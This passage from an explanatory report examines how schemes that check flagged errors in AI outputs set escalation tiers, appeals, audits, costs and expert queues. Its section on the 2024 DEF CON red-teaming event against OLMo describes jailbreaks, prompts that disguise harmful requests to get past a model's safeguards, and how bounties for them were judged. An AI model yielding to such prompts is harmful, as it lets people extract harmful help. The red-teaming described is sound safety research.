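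In mathematics, AI models now find many of the errors that experts then confirm. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research organisation. In a notice dated 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid, but held back corrected scores until people had reviewed the problems thoroughly.

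The corrected version followed on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the organisation corrected 135 problems and removed 12. These 147 problems are 42% of the original 350, a larger share than the AI-assisted review had flagged as fatally wrong a month earlier. The total may include less serious errors or ones that reviewers found later. Epoch doesn't give the share of AI flags that its reviewers upheld, and it can't be calculated from the two percentages.

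### Pay, time and narrow specialities

Cecil and Freedman paid certified general practitioners $130 an hour. At that rate, a five-minute check costs about $11 and a fifty-minute one about $108. Published times for expert checks of this kind are scarce and describe very different work. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could stop verifying after five minutes. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours to solve, and the hardest ones several days. Confirming a flagged error should be quicker than solving the problem, but an expert who has to work out the correct answer saves much less time.

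Those estimates apply to a researcher who already knows the relevant branch, and a scheme can have enough hours overall but too few in one branch. Suppose a scheme employs 40 mathematicians for five hours a week each, a total of 200 hours, and receives 60 flags a week that take two hours each, a total of 120 hours. If 15 of the flags concern algebraic geometry and only one of the 40 works in that field, those flags need 30 hours and the scheme has five. The other mathematicians may be idle, and paying them more wouldn't help. The algebraic geometer might work longer for more money, but only up to a point, and a second opinion requires another algebraic geometer.

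Recruitment platforms make this mismatch easy to overlook because they sort people into broad categories. Cecil and Freedman's questions were about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections, which have their own specialists, but the doctors they hired came from the platform's pool of general practitioners. Academic projects also run short of people. Citing limited resources, Yeadon and colleagues obtained human labels for only 174 of their 237 physics solutions, and almost none of the solutions in the main study had two annotators. Two of the eight people recruited for the trial round never finished it.

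Some checks require two rare skills at once. Comparing a Lean statement with the original problem, for example, requires knowledge of both Lean and the mathematics. Epoch AI released a set of 68 problems stated in Lean, with 50 statements taken from an existing Google project and the other 18 written by AI. It acknowledged that its staff weren't Lean experts and that errors might remain. It said it was still looking for experts to review the statements.

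Even fewer experts can check research-level work. Abouzaid and Srivastava (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, tested AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' own research and published referee reports on the solutions. The problems came from a broad range of fields, so a referee for one might be poorly qualified to judge the next. The mathematician who posed a problem may be the person best able to judge a solution, but may not be impartial if the solution contradicts their own.

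A labelling scheme can save its experts' time by recording which speciality each flag needs, as Zhai and colleagues did for their 689 uncertain questions. It can also send the expert one narrow question instead of the whole output. In the Basquin's law dispute, a second rater can check the arithmetic, so the engineer only has to say whether one million cycles is an accepted limit, which someone who works in the field could probably do in a minute.

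## When to pass a case up to the next checker

Experts are the scarcest checkers, so a labelling scheme needs rules for which flags go to them and which ones automated tests or a second rater can settle. Each level of checking is called a tier, and passing a case to the next tier is called escalation. The cheapest tier usually comes first, because every flag it settles saves the cost of a better check.

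### What each tier may decide

An adjudicator can confirm a flag, reject it, return it to the rater for more evidence or escalate it. The table suggests when each tier should take each action.

| Tier | Confirm | Reject | Return to the rater | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The output and a trusted reference give different results, and only one result can be right | The output matches the trusted reference, and only one result can be right | The test doesn't run, or the input is illegal | There is no reference, or two references disagree |
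| Second rater or AI model | The specification or source plainly contradicts the output | The specification or source plainly supports the output | The flag lacks a location, a source or an expected result | The checker can't tell, or two checkers disagree |
| Expert | The error is real and serious enough to count | The output is right, or the fault is too minor | One missing detail would settle the question | No tier is left, so the output becomes "unresolved" |

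If there is no reference for the median function, the harness should pass the flag to a second rater, who can usually settle it by reading the specification. If the answer depends on which definition of the median a particular field normally uses, an expert should check the flag.

When a checker rejects a flag, the output should go back to the label it had before rather than being cleared, because the rater may have missed a different input on which the function fails. Under the single-objection rule, one confirmed flag is enough to settle the label. If an output has three flags, it makes sense to check the one with a failing test first, because if that test holds, nobody has to read the other two to label the output.

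A flag can go back and forth for weeks, so returning it once is probably enough. If the rater still hasn't supplied the missing input or source, the adjudicator can move the flag to the separate route for suspected errors that haven't been demonstrated.

### Flags that should skip a tier

The harness can't run a contradicting source, so a flag that relies on one goes first to a second rater. A flag that claims a fault in the specification should go to whoever maintains the tasks, because a correction can mean rejudging every output for that task, as it did on Codeforces after the illegal inputs.

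Whether to skip the second rater depends on what share of flags they can settle. Suppose a second rater costs $5 per flag and an expert costs $33. Asking the second rater first adds $5 to every flag and saves $33 on each one they settle, so it saves money if they settle more than 15% of flags (5/33), provided that their answers are reliable. If second raters answer "I can't tell" to nine in ten flags about drug doses, those flags should go straight to a pharmacist. The people running a scheme can find such subjects by recording how often second raters give that answer in each one.

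### Labels for undecided outputs

An output with unresolved flags should be labelled "pending" and kept out of training and evaluation until an adjudicator has confirmed one flag or rejected them all. If it counted as correct in the meantime, a backlog of unchecked flags would let faulty outputs into the training data. If it counted as wrong, any rater could cause a sound output to be treated as wrong for days by flagging it. Pending cases need a deadline, because adjudicators who can choose their work will tend to leave the hardest ones until last.

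An output becomes "unresolved" when the last tier can't settle a flag or the deadline passes. Developers can usually leave such outputs out of training, but leaving them out of an evaluation hides some of the uncertainty. Suppose adjudicators confirm errors in 100 of 1,000 outputs and leave 40 unresolved. The model's error rate, counting only flagged errors, is then between 10% and 14%, and the developers should publish both figures. Dropping the 40 outputs gives 10.4%, which would be right only if they contained errors about as often as the other 960. They probably contain errors more often, since a rater flagged every one of them and no adjudicator dismissed the flag.

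### Layered review at DEF CON

In August 2024, the hacking conference DEF CON hosted a public search for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 in prize money (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024, *To Err is AI*). Each report had to show that the model violated its documentation. A panel from the Allen Institute and its partner, UL Research Institutes, judged whether the flaw was important, supported by the evidence and contrary to the documentation.

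McGregor and colleagues compare judging one report to a small peer review. To save time, the panel fully reviewed only the reports that had passed quicker checks. Most reports went back to the participants at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. Usually the participant had shown one example of a known kind of failure, but the panel wanted evidence that the model failed systematically.

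This frustrated hackers who were used to proving a security flaw with a single working attack. During the first day, the panel introduced a $50 bounty for interesting single examples and kept the $500 bounty for systematic failures. The smaller bounty attracted many jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Participants could mass-produce these. At the end of the day, the panel ruled that jailbreaks no longer qualified for $50, so participants could earn money from them only by demonstrating a general failure and competing for the $500 bounty.

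McGregor and colleagues still recommend paying something for single examples, within limits. They describe a security engineer who began with individual jailbreaks and complained about both the original standard and the later change. After several talks with the panel, he won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, bringing his total to $2,350. They believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments and would not have reached the larger prizes without the stricter rule. If they are right, returning a flag with an explanation can improve the rater's later flags too.

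Two other features of the event would suit a labelling scheme. The software recorded every prompt and response, so participants couldn't submit only the failures. Spot checks of these records found several reports whose data didn't support their claims. The panel could also consult specialists, including experts on the legal system, on questions it couldn't answer itself. McGregor and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't judge reports about some use of a model should consider prohibiting that use. The organisers of a labelling scheme could similarly exclude subjects for which they have no qualified adjudicator, though they would then learn nothing about the model's errors on those subjects.

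The comparison with labelling holds only in part. A rater only has to prove that a single output is wrong, whereas one bad response proves little about a model that everyone expects to fail sometimes. The most common reason for rejection at DEF CON would therefore seldom apply to labelling. The event shows that a small panel can review 200 reports in stages, but not how accurately, because McGregor and colleagues don't measure how often the first stage sent back a report that deserved a full review.

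### When an expert check is worth its price

Let q be the probability that a flag is valid, given everything the lower tiers have found. Let M be the cost of missing an error and W the cost of marking a sound output as wrong. Without an expert, the adjudicator can reject the flag, at an expected cost of q × M, or uphold it, at an expected cost of (1 − q) × W. The adjudicator should choose the smaller of these. An expert who never errs would remove that cost entirely for a price c, so the check is worth buying when

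min(q × M, (1 − q) × W) > c.

Suppose a missed error costs $200 and a wrong rejection of the output costs $100. Fifteen minutes of an expert's time costs about $33 at $130 an hour, the rate that Cecil and Freedman paid doctors. The check is worth paying for if q is above 0.17 (33/200) and 1 − q is above 0.33 (33/100), so q must be between about 0.17 and 0.67. The adjudicator should reject the flag without asking the expert if q is below that range, and uphold it without asking if q is above.

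Checking a flag is most valuable when either decision about it has the same expected cost. With these costs, that happens when q is one third, and the expected cost is about $67. A check that costs more than $67 is therefore not worth buying for any flag.

| Length of the expert check | Price at $130 an hour | Flags worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $11 | q between about 0.05 and 0.89 |
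| 15 minutes | $33 | q between about 0.17 and 0.67 |
| 30 minutes | $65 | q between about 0.33 and 0.35 |
| 50 minutes | $108 | None |

Asking the expert one narrow question, such as whether one million cycles is an accepted limit, therefore saves time on flags that would have gone to the expert anyway. It also makes an expert check worthwhile for many flags that a scheme would otherwise have to settle by guessing.

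The rule can be applied to the earlier example of second raters, in which 33 of 100 flags are valid and a second rater confirms 90% of the valid flags and 15% of the invalid ones. After a confirmation q is 0.75, and after a rejection it is about 0.05. Both values lie outside the range for a $33 check, so the second rater's verdict should stand. If two second raters disagree, q is 0.26 and the flag should go to the expert. Most flags to which the second rater answers "I can't tell" should also go to the expert, because q stays near its starting value of 0.33.

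The limits depend on the cost of each kind of mistake. If missing a dangerous drug dose costs $2,000 instead of $200, the lowest q at which a 15-minute check is worth paying for falls to about 0.02. The upper limit stays at 0.67 because it depends on the cost of rejecting a sound output.

A scheme with plenty of outputs can also discard a doubtful one. If replacing it costs $20 and checking it costs $33, discarding is cheaper. This may be sensible for training data, even though it loses informative cases, but it is a poor choice for evaluation because removing the hard cases changes what the developers are measuring.

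The rule assumes that q is calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the flags with a q of 0.3 turn out to be valid. An adjudicator's confidence may be far from calibrated. A better starting point is the confirmation rate among past flags of the same kind, with the same sort of demonstration and the same verdict from the tier below. The rule also needs values for M and W, which nobody can measure precisely. Trying several plausible pairs will show which flags should be passed up under all of them.

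The assumption that experts never err matters even more. Suppose an expert upholds 90% of valid flags and 10% of false ones. The expert's mistakes then reduce the value of the check by an average of 0.1 × q × $200 + 0.1 × (1 − q) × $100. The range of q in which a $33 check is worth buying shrinks to between about 0.23 and 0.52. If the expert upholds 90% of valid flags but also 60% of false ones, as the experts in *EduPanel* would if they treated false flags like other undeserved criticism, the check is worth at most $20, so it would not be worth $33 for any flag.

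### A trigger that fired on a third of cases

Many schemes escalate a case when checkers disagree or say they are unsure. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used such a trigger in a benchmark of AI systems that review scientific papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and collected reviews from twelve systems. For each planted error, three AI judges from different companies then decided whether the review had found it. If the judges split two to one or reported low confidence, a single AI model was given the full paper and made the decision again.

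The judges agreed unanimously in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions, but the trigger still escalated 34.9%, or about 1,425. The second look confirmed the first majority in 92.3% of the escalated cases. It changed about 110 verdicts, which is 2.7% of the total and one for every 13 escalations. Only 6.5% of decisions were split, so at least four fifths of the escalations followed a unanimous vote by judges who were unsure.

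The extra looks probably cost little because an AI model did them. Sending the same cases to an expert at $33 each would cost more than it saved. If the expert changed 7.7% of verdicts and every change prevented a $200 mistake, the average escalation would save about $15. A scheme should therefore record how often each trigger leads to a different verdict, since disagreement between checkers may justify an expert's time even if a checker's stated doubt doesn't.

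The 92.3% doesn't show that the first verdicts were right, because the model that took the second look, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had also been one of the three original judges and may often have repeated its own mistake. For one randomly chosen paper, one of the researchers repeated the judges' work without seeing their verdicts. The researcher agreed with the judges on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the judges had credited a review with finding an error that the researcher thought it had missed. So 3.8% of the verdicts on that paper were still in dispute after escalation, more than the 2.7% that escalation had changed across the whole benchmark. One paper and one annotator are too few to settle the matter, but a second look by the same model doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

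These judges also had an easier task than the adjudicator of a flag, because they knew what the planted error was and only had to look for it in the review. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave a similar panel the harder task of deciding whether general complaints about the unaltered papers were justified, the correlation between two judges' verdicts fell from at least 0.90 to between 0.32 and 0.58. An adjudicator of flags has no list of planted errors either, so a rule that passes cases up when judges disagree would apply more often in a labelling scheme.

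The kind of error flagged may be more useful than checkers' stated confidence in deciding which cases to pass up. On the unaltered machine-learning papers, the benchmark's checks classed 67% of the leading systems' complaints about mathematics as false. For astrophysics papers the figure was 30%, and only 3% of complaints about general matters, such as contradictions between sections, were classed as false. Some of the remaining complaints were ambiguous, so q is at most 0.33, 0.70 and 0.97 respectively. If flags in a labelling scheme followed the same pattern, experts would be most useful checking the mathematical flags about machine learning, and most of the general flags could stand without an expert check.

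### Appeals

A rater who loses at a low tier may still be right, and an appeal gives the case another way to reach a higher checker. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose an appeal process for people who report flaws in AI models to the companies that sell the models. The company first checks whether the submitted examples match the report. It then decides whether the behaviour violates the model's stated purpose and limits. If the evidence supports the report but is incomplete, the company can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds. The reporter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel.

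The panel exists because the company is judging a complaint about its own product, and may be the only party able to verify it. If the company argues, for example, that a reporter picked unrepresentative examples, the panel could ask for the company's own data and decide with the company whether the reporter may see it. Cattell and colleagues expect companies and reporters to resolve the vast majority of cases themselves, as happens with software vulnerability reports, which would keep the panel's workload light.

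That expectation remains untested for AI flaws. Cattell and colleagues planned the DEF CON event as a pilot of their proposal, including the independent panel. But McGregor and colleagues report that the adjudicators came from the organisations behind the model's safety programme. Volunteer ombudspeople helped participants improve their reports and discuss them with the adjudicators, but McGregor and colleagues mention no independent body that could overrule the adjudicators.

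In a labelling scheme, a rater whose flag is rejected should be able to appeal to a higher tier, where the new checker should see the evidence before the earlier verdict. A small deposit would discourage hopeless appeals. If a confirmed flag pays $5 and a failed appeal loses a $1 deposit, appealing pays on average when the rater's chance of winning is above one in six. This happens to match the lower limit of 0.17 for a $33 expert check. But people who find faults tend to overrate them, so raters would probably appeal more often than this implies.

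Appeals correct only wrongly rejected flags. A rater whose valid flag is rejected loses money and has a reason to complain, but nobody loses money when an adjudicator upholds a false flag. The victim of a hack on Codeforces can protest that the test was unfair, but an AI model whose sound answer is labeled "wrong" has no one to protest for it. Whoever runs the scheme therefore has to look for wrongly upheld flags without waiting for an appeal.

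### Testing adjudicators with known cases

One way to measure adjudicators' errors is to mix demonstrations whose correct verdict is already known into their ordinary work, then count how often they reject valid ones and uphold invalid ones. Adjudicators shouldn't be able to tell these cases from real ones, or they will take more care over them.

Researchers have already built five datasets of long solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or marked its specific errors. A marked error, with the expert's explanation, can serve as a valid demonstration. An invalid one can be made by writing a plausible objection to a solution that the experts confirmed. Objections that real raters submitted and experts rejected would be better, because invented ones may be too easy to dismiss.

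Planting errors gives closely matched pairs of valid and invalid demonstrations. One paper that Zubeldia and colleagues used described a method that was about 200 times faster and cut a calculation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. They changed the 4 to a 6. A rater could demonstrate this error by dividing 13 hours by 200, which gives 3.9 minutes. A rater could also use that result to object to the original 4, but this demonstration would be invalid because the paper was giving round figures. An adjudicator who upheld the objection would have checked the arithmetic but ignored the context.

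A scheme needs a fair number of seeded cases. An adjudicator who upholds 5% of invalid demonstrations has a 95% chance of upholding at least one in a set of 59. Estimating an error rate of around 15% to within five percentage points takes about 200 cases. Seeded cases can also be unrepresentative. Planted errors may be more obvious than natural ones, and an AI adjudicator may have seen cases from a public dataset during training.

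### Auditing closed cases

Re-examining a sample of real decisions avoids the problem of artificial cases, but someone has to establish the right answers. The sample must include rejected flags as well as confirmed ones, because an auditor who read only the confirmed ones would find no errors by an adjudicator who rejected every flag.

Qi and Wang (2026) show in *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* that the rejections can reveal a lot. They wanted to train an image question-answering model on its own mistakes, so they collected questions on which its answer contradicted the stored label. Because many of the labels were wrong, three AI judges then answered each question without seeing the label or the model's answer. The questions came in pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if a majority of the judges agreed with both labels. They dropped pairs that the judges found ambiguous.

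One of the researchers examined 100 of these apparent failures. The table compares that person's classification with the judges' decisions.

| Human classification | Number of cases | Kept by the judges | Discarded by the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was wrong | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| The stored label was wrong | 37 | 1 | 36 |
| Ambiguous | 18 | 4 | 14 |

Of the 35 cases that the judges kept, 30 were real model errors, a precision of 85.7%. But the judges also discarded 15 of the 45 real errors, which an auditor who checked only the kept cases would have missed. The judges' recall, the share of real errors they kept, was therefore 66.7%, though with so few cases the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%. Qi and Wang also point out that they had used these 100 cases to calibrate the judges, so the figures don't come from an independent test. A scheme should use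 one set of cases to adjust its adjudicators and another to measure their performance.

Even this imperfect filter made a large difference to training. The original model answered 87.4% of the pairs correctly on separate questions that a person had labelled. Training on the failures that the judges kept raised this to 92.4%, while training on unchecked failures lowered it to 80.8%. The failures came from an automatic comparison with stored labels, not from paid raters, but the result is still direct evidence that training on unverified claims of error can make a model worse.

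Auditors should look especially closely at decisions that one vote settled. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), Fang, Hua and colleagues designed an audit for a strict version of the any-flag rule, in which an AI model reviews each proof eight times and a single report of a substantive error is enough to reject it. They sort the proofs by how many of the eight reviews found no error, and aim to draw equal numbers from four groups: all eight, exactly seven, one to six, and none. Proofs with seven clean reviews get their own group because one different vote would have reversed the decision.

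The human auditors see the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but not the reviews or the name of the model that wrote the proof. They can mark a proof as impossible to judge. Because the first auditor can be wrong, a second person independently examines 30% of the sample, and a third settles disagreements and doubtful cases.

Oversampling close decisions distorts the estimate of the overall error rate unless the auditors correct for it. Suppose a scheme has closed 900 clear cases and 100 that were decided by one vote, and auditors re-examine 50 of each. They find one mistake among the clear cases (2%) and 15 among the close ones (30%). The error rate in the sample is 16%, but scaling each group back to its real size gives 18 mistakes among the clear cases and 30 among the close ones, or 4.8% of the 1,000. A simple random sample of 100 would have contained only about ten close cases,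 too few to show how unreliable they were.

Fang and colleagues report that human auditors accepted 68.4% of the proofs that a single review had rejected. That would mean a lone, unchecked AI objection was wrong about two thirds of the time. The audit's design is more useful than its results, and this figure needs caution because the paper's numbers fit together poorly. Its audit table implies that 42.3% of all proofs passed all eight reviews. The models in its main comparison had pass rates between 13% and 44%, so a pooled share that close to the best model's rate is hard to explain.

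An audit of closed flags cannot find errors that nobody flagged. Qi and Wang began with cases in which the model disagreed with the stored label, so they would never have examined a question on which both were wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro had the same limit. In the earlier example of three raters who each catch 30% of errors, 343 of 1,000 wrong outputs receive no flag and would keep the label "correct" even if every adjudicator were perfect. To estimate how many errors went unflagged, experts have to check a random sample of unflagged outputs from beginning to end, which takes far longer per output than checking a flag.

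## Calculating the cost and the number of checkers needed

The cost of checking depends on how many flags need a decision, what share of them reaches each tier, and what one check costs there. For a harness, second raters and experts, the formula is

total cost = F × (c₁ + r₂c₂ + r₃c₃).

F is the number of flags to check. One check costs c₁ with the harness, c₂ with a second rater and c₃ with an expert. The share of flags that reaches the second rater is r₂, and the share that reaches the expert is r₃. The harness needs no share variable because every flag starts there.

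### A worked example

In the earlier example, three raters check 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong. Each rater catches 30% of the wrong outputs and flags 5% of the sound ones, so together they submit 900 flags on wrong outputs and 1,350 on sound ones. Checking stops on an output once one flag is confirmed, so the 657 wrong outputs with at least one flag need 657 checks. All 1,350 false flags need a check, because refuting one doesn't rule out the others on the same output. F is therefore 657 + 1,350 = 2,007, if every flag on a wrong output is valid and the adjudicators never err.

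Suppose an expert takes 20 minutes per flag and costs $100 an hour. Experts working alone would need 669 hours and cost $66,900. Suppose instead that a harness settles 60% of the flags at $0.05 a check, and second raters settle half of the rest at $2.50 a check. These prices and shares are illustrative.

| Tier | Flags that reach it | Price per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | 2,007 | $0.05 | $100 |
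| Second rater | 803 | $2.50 | $2,007 |
| Expert | 401 | $33.33 | $13,380 |
| Total | | | about $15,500 |

The experts' work falls to about 134 hours, and each confirmed error costs $24 instead of $102. Experts see a fifth of the flags but account for 86% of the cost, so the total depends more on the share of flags the lower tiers settle than on what those tiers cost. If second raters settled 40% of their flags instead of 50%, the experts would cost about $2,700 more, which exceeds the entire cost of the second raters.

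### Published prices

The harness price hardly affects the total. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), which collects programming tasks, ran each candidate task three times to exclude tests with unstable results. Doing the same in the example would triple the harness price to $0.15 and add about $200 to the total. Even a price of $1 would add only $1,900.

The $2.50 for second raters may be slightly low. The specialists who annotated *ExpertQA* (2023) earned $15 an hour and took an average of 13.83 minutes for each question and its answer, which comes to about $3.46. An AI model can be cheaper. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labelling the opinions in one short text costs about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro and at most $0.0025 with a model the researchers run themselves. That task is probably easier than judging a disputed error. Paying $0.36 instead of $2.50 would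 cut the total in the worked example by about 11%, if the model settled as many flags as the second raters, and as accurately.

Expert checks vary far more in price. For *LexPilot* (2026), a test of AI legal advice, two people with master's degrees in law earned $15 an hour. Each reviewed 800 consultations in 15 hours to decide whether any information was missing. That comes to 68 seconds and $0.28 per consultation. At the $130 an hour that Cecil and Freedman paid doctors, a fifty-minute check costs $108, nearly 400 times as much, because the hourly rate is about nine times as high and the check takes 44 times as long. People running a scheme should time their own experts on a sample of flags before relying on the formula.

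That sample should consist of flags that the lower tiers couldn't settle, and these will probably take longer than average to check. If each took 40 minutes instead of 20, the total in the example would rise from $15,500 to $28,900.

### When errors are rare

The formula can also show how many flags need checking for each error that adjudicators confirm. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, k the number of raters, f the chance that a rater flags a sound output, and d the share of wrong outputs that at least one rater flags. The number of checks per confirmed error is

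1 + kf(1 − e) / (de).

The 1 is the check that confirms the error, and the second term is the number of checks spent on false flags. In the example, this gives 1 + 0.135/0.0657, or about 3 checks per confirmed error. The table shows the results of changing one input at a time.

| Case | Flags to check | Total cost | Cost per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2,007 | $15,500 | $24 |
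| Experts cost $50 an hour instead of $100 | 2,007 | $8,800 | $13 |
| Raters flag 10% of sound outputs instead of 5% | 3,357 | $25,900 | $39 |
| No harness, so every flag starts with a second rater | 2,007 | $38,500 | $59 |
| 1% of outputs are wrong instead of 10% | 1,551 | $12,000 | $182 |

In the last row, the model makes a tenth as many mistakes, but the number of flags to check falls by less than a quarter because most flags come from sound outputs. Experts still need about 103 hours, but the scheme confirms only 66 errors instead of 657. Checks per confirmed error rise from about 3 to about 24.

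Cheaper experts can't make up for this. The harness and second raters alone would cost about $25 for each confirmed error, so the scheme would cost more per error than in the original example even if the experts worked for nothing. Lowering the experts' hourly price reduces only their part of the bill, which can't fall below zero. The whole cost of checking false flags rises in proportion to the ratio of sound to wrong outputs, which has no upper limit. If one output in a thousand is wrong, each confirmed error takes about 229 checks.

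How rare errors are also affects whether checking is worthwhile. The earlier escalation rule is based on a cost of $200 per missed error. When 1% of outputs are wrong, using experts alone would cost $787 per confirmed error, so rejecting every flag unread would be cheaper. Using all three tiers lowers this to $182, which makes checking only just worthwhile.

A scheme can do more to reduce false flags. If raters flagged 1% of sound outputs instead of 5%, and still caught as many errors, the number of checks per confirmed error would fall from about 24 to 5.5. Requiring raters to demonstrate errors may reduce false flags, though it may also lower d.

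### Expert checks per valid flag

In the worked example, a second rater could confirm a flag without asking an expert. A more cautious scheme might let the lower tier reject flags but require an expert to confirm the rest. Nie and colleagues, who built OSVerify, give a formula for this arrangement. It counts the AI-written solutions that experts must read, on average, for each valid one that gets through a filter:

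1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR)).

Here p is the share of solutions that are valid before filtering. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of invalid solutions that the filter rejects. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of valid solutions that it rejects. Of all solutions, a share p(1 − FNR) are valid and pass the filter, and a share (1 − p)(1 − TNR) are invalid and pass. The formula is the sum of these two shares divided by the first.

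Suppose 1% of solutions are valid. Without a filter, experts read 100 solutions for each valid one. In the test where the researchers set OSVerify's threshold on separate solutions, it rejected 77.6% of invalid solutions (TNR) and 4% of valid ones (FNR), which would reduce the number experts read to about 24. A looser threshold for rejection raised TNR to 81% and FNR to 6%, which would reduce the number to 21. The test included only 50 valid solutions, so the difference between 4% and 6% is a single solution.

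In a labelling scheme, "valid" has to describe the flag, not the output. Then p is the share of flags that are valid, TNR is the share of invalid flags that the lower tier rejects, and FNR is the share of valid flags that it rejects. The table assumes an FNR of 10% wherever there is a filter.

| Share of flags that are valid | No filter | Filter rejects 85% of false flags | Filter rejects 95% of false flags |
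|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (10% of outputs wrong) | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 4.2% (1% of outputs wrong) | 24 | 4.8 | 2.3 |

A better filter saves experts more reading when errors are rare. Raising TNR from 85% to 95% cuts their reading by about a sixth in the first row and by more than half in the second.

A filter can have a low number in this table and still reject most valid flags. For example, if a third of flags are valid, a filter that rejects 99% of false flags and 60% of valid ones leaves experts with only 1.05 checks per valid flag that reaches them. This is why Nie and colleagues capped FNR before comparing TNR.

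### How long a flag waits

Flags can wait even when a scheme has enough expert hours, because they don't arrive evenly. If an expert clears an average of three flags an hour and an average of 2.4 arrive, the expert is busy 80% of the time. This share is called the load. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a flag's arrival to the decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the average number of flags the expert can clear in an hour and λ is the average number that arrive in an hour. Here that is 1/(3 − 2.4), or about 1.7 hours.

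| Load | Flags arriving per hour | Average time to a decision | Average number of undecided flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.7 hours | 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 1.7 hours | 4 |
| 95% | 2.85 | 6.7 hours | 19 |
| 99% | 2.97 | 33 hours | 99 |

The times include the 20-minute check. At 95% load, the expert has only three spare minutes an hour to clear a backlog, so several flags arriving together can delay decisions for days.

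In the queueing model, a single expert checks flags that arrive independently at a constant average rate. Checking times follow an exponential distribution, so most checks are short and a few are very long. Flags stay in the queue until they are checked. Times are in working hours, so 33 hours is most of a working week. Real flags will often arrive in batches, for example when raters start on a new model's outputs, and this makes the waits longer.

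Checking times may also vary more or less than the model assumes. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the average wait before a check begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here ρ is the load, m is the average checking time, and c² is the variance of the checking times divided by m². For an exponential distribution, c² is 1, so a flag at 80% load waits 80 minutes before its check begins. If every check took exactly 20 minutes, the wait would be 40 minutes. If nine checks in ten took 10 minutes and the tenth took 110, the average would still be 20 minutes, but the wait would be 130 minutes. A few very long cases therefore delay all the others, which is another reason to send experts narrow questions.

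Bartolucci and Vivo also find that when a queue builds up, a reviewer can best keep total delay low by leaving more low-risk outputs unchecked and spending less time on the rest. This result comes from a mathematical model, but if real experts act this way, error rates measured in quiet weeks will understate those in busy weeks.

### When flags arrive faster than experts can clear them

Above 100% load, the backlog keeps growing. If 3.3 flags arrive each hour and the expert clears three, the backlog grows by 12 flags in a 40-hour week. After ten weeks it holds 120 flags, and a new flag waits about 40 hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for reviewing AI output, also calculates delay by dividing the backlog by the number of cases reviewers clear per hour. It distinguishes lasting overload from temporary overload. If total arrivals over any period never exceed capacity by more than 50 flags,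 the backlog never grows by more than 50.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes the same limit for scientific claims. It defines "verification pressure" as the number of claims times the work needed to check each one, divided by the capacity for checking. When this exceeds one, reviewers can check only some of the claims.

According to *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), if machines can check a share m of flags and people have time for a share v of the rest, the total share checked is m + (1 − m)v. With a harness that settles 60% of flags and enough people for half of the rest, 80% of flags get a decision. If the number of flags then doubles and the staff stays the same, the share falls to 70%, and all the unchecked flags are ones that need a person.

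Even checkers who become much more productive can fall behind if reports keep arriving faster than they can process them. The US standards agency NIST (2026) adds severity scores and lists of affected products to published reports of software vulnerabilities. In 2025 it processed nearly 42,000 reports, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and the agency couldn't clear a backlog that dated from early 2024. Small teams have the same problem. In *The pressure* (2026), the founder of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, writes that the project now receives more than one security report a day, about double the rate of 2025. He spends almost all his days on them, because the backlog grows unless the team keeps up with new reports.

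The number of experts a scheme needs is the hours of expert checking divided by the product of the hours each expert works and the target load. If the 10,000 outputs in the worked example arrive every week, the three tiers leave 134 hours of expert work a week. If each expert works 35 hours a week at 80% load, that takes five experts. Without the lower tiers, it would take 24.

Experts who can all judge the same flags should share one queue. At 80% load, a flag waits about 11 minutes on average when five experts share a queue, compared with 80 minutes when one expert works alone. If a scheme has only one algebraic geometer, no one else can take flags in algebraic geometry, so that person's load needs to stay well below 80% if decisions have to be quick.

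### Costs outside the formula

The $0.05 price of a harness check excludes the cost of building the harness, which needs a working environment containing the software that the program under test depends on. *Dockerless* (2026), which proposes an AI judge that works without such environments, calls building them "prohibitively expensive" and notes that many real projects lack usable tests. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, had AI agents try to set up 200 Python projects, most of them chosen because another agent had failed to configure them within ten steps. Their system succeeded on 81.0% of the projects and Claude Code on 71.5%. They stopped at 200 projects because establishing how many tests each one should contain took repeated attempts by an expensive model.

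The checking code needs maintenance too. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a set of tasks for AI agents that operate a computer, lists faults that took time to discover. For instance, a common library for reading spreadsheets returns the text of a formula, such as "=SUM(A1:A10)", instead of its result. Checking code that compared this text with the expected number would reject a correct spreadsheet.

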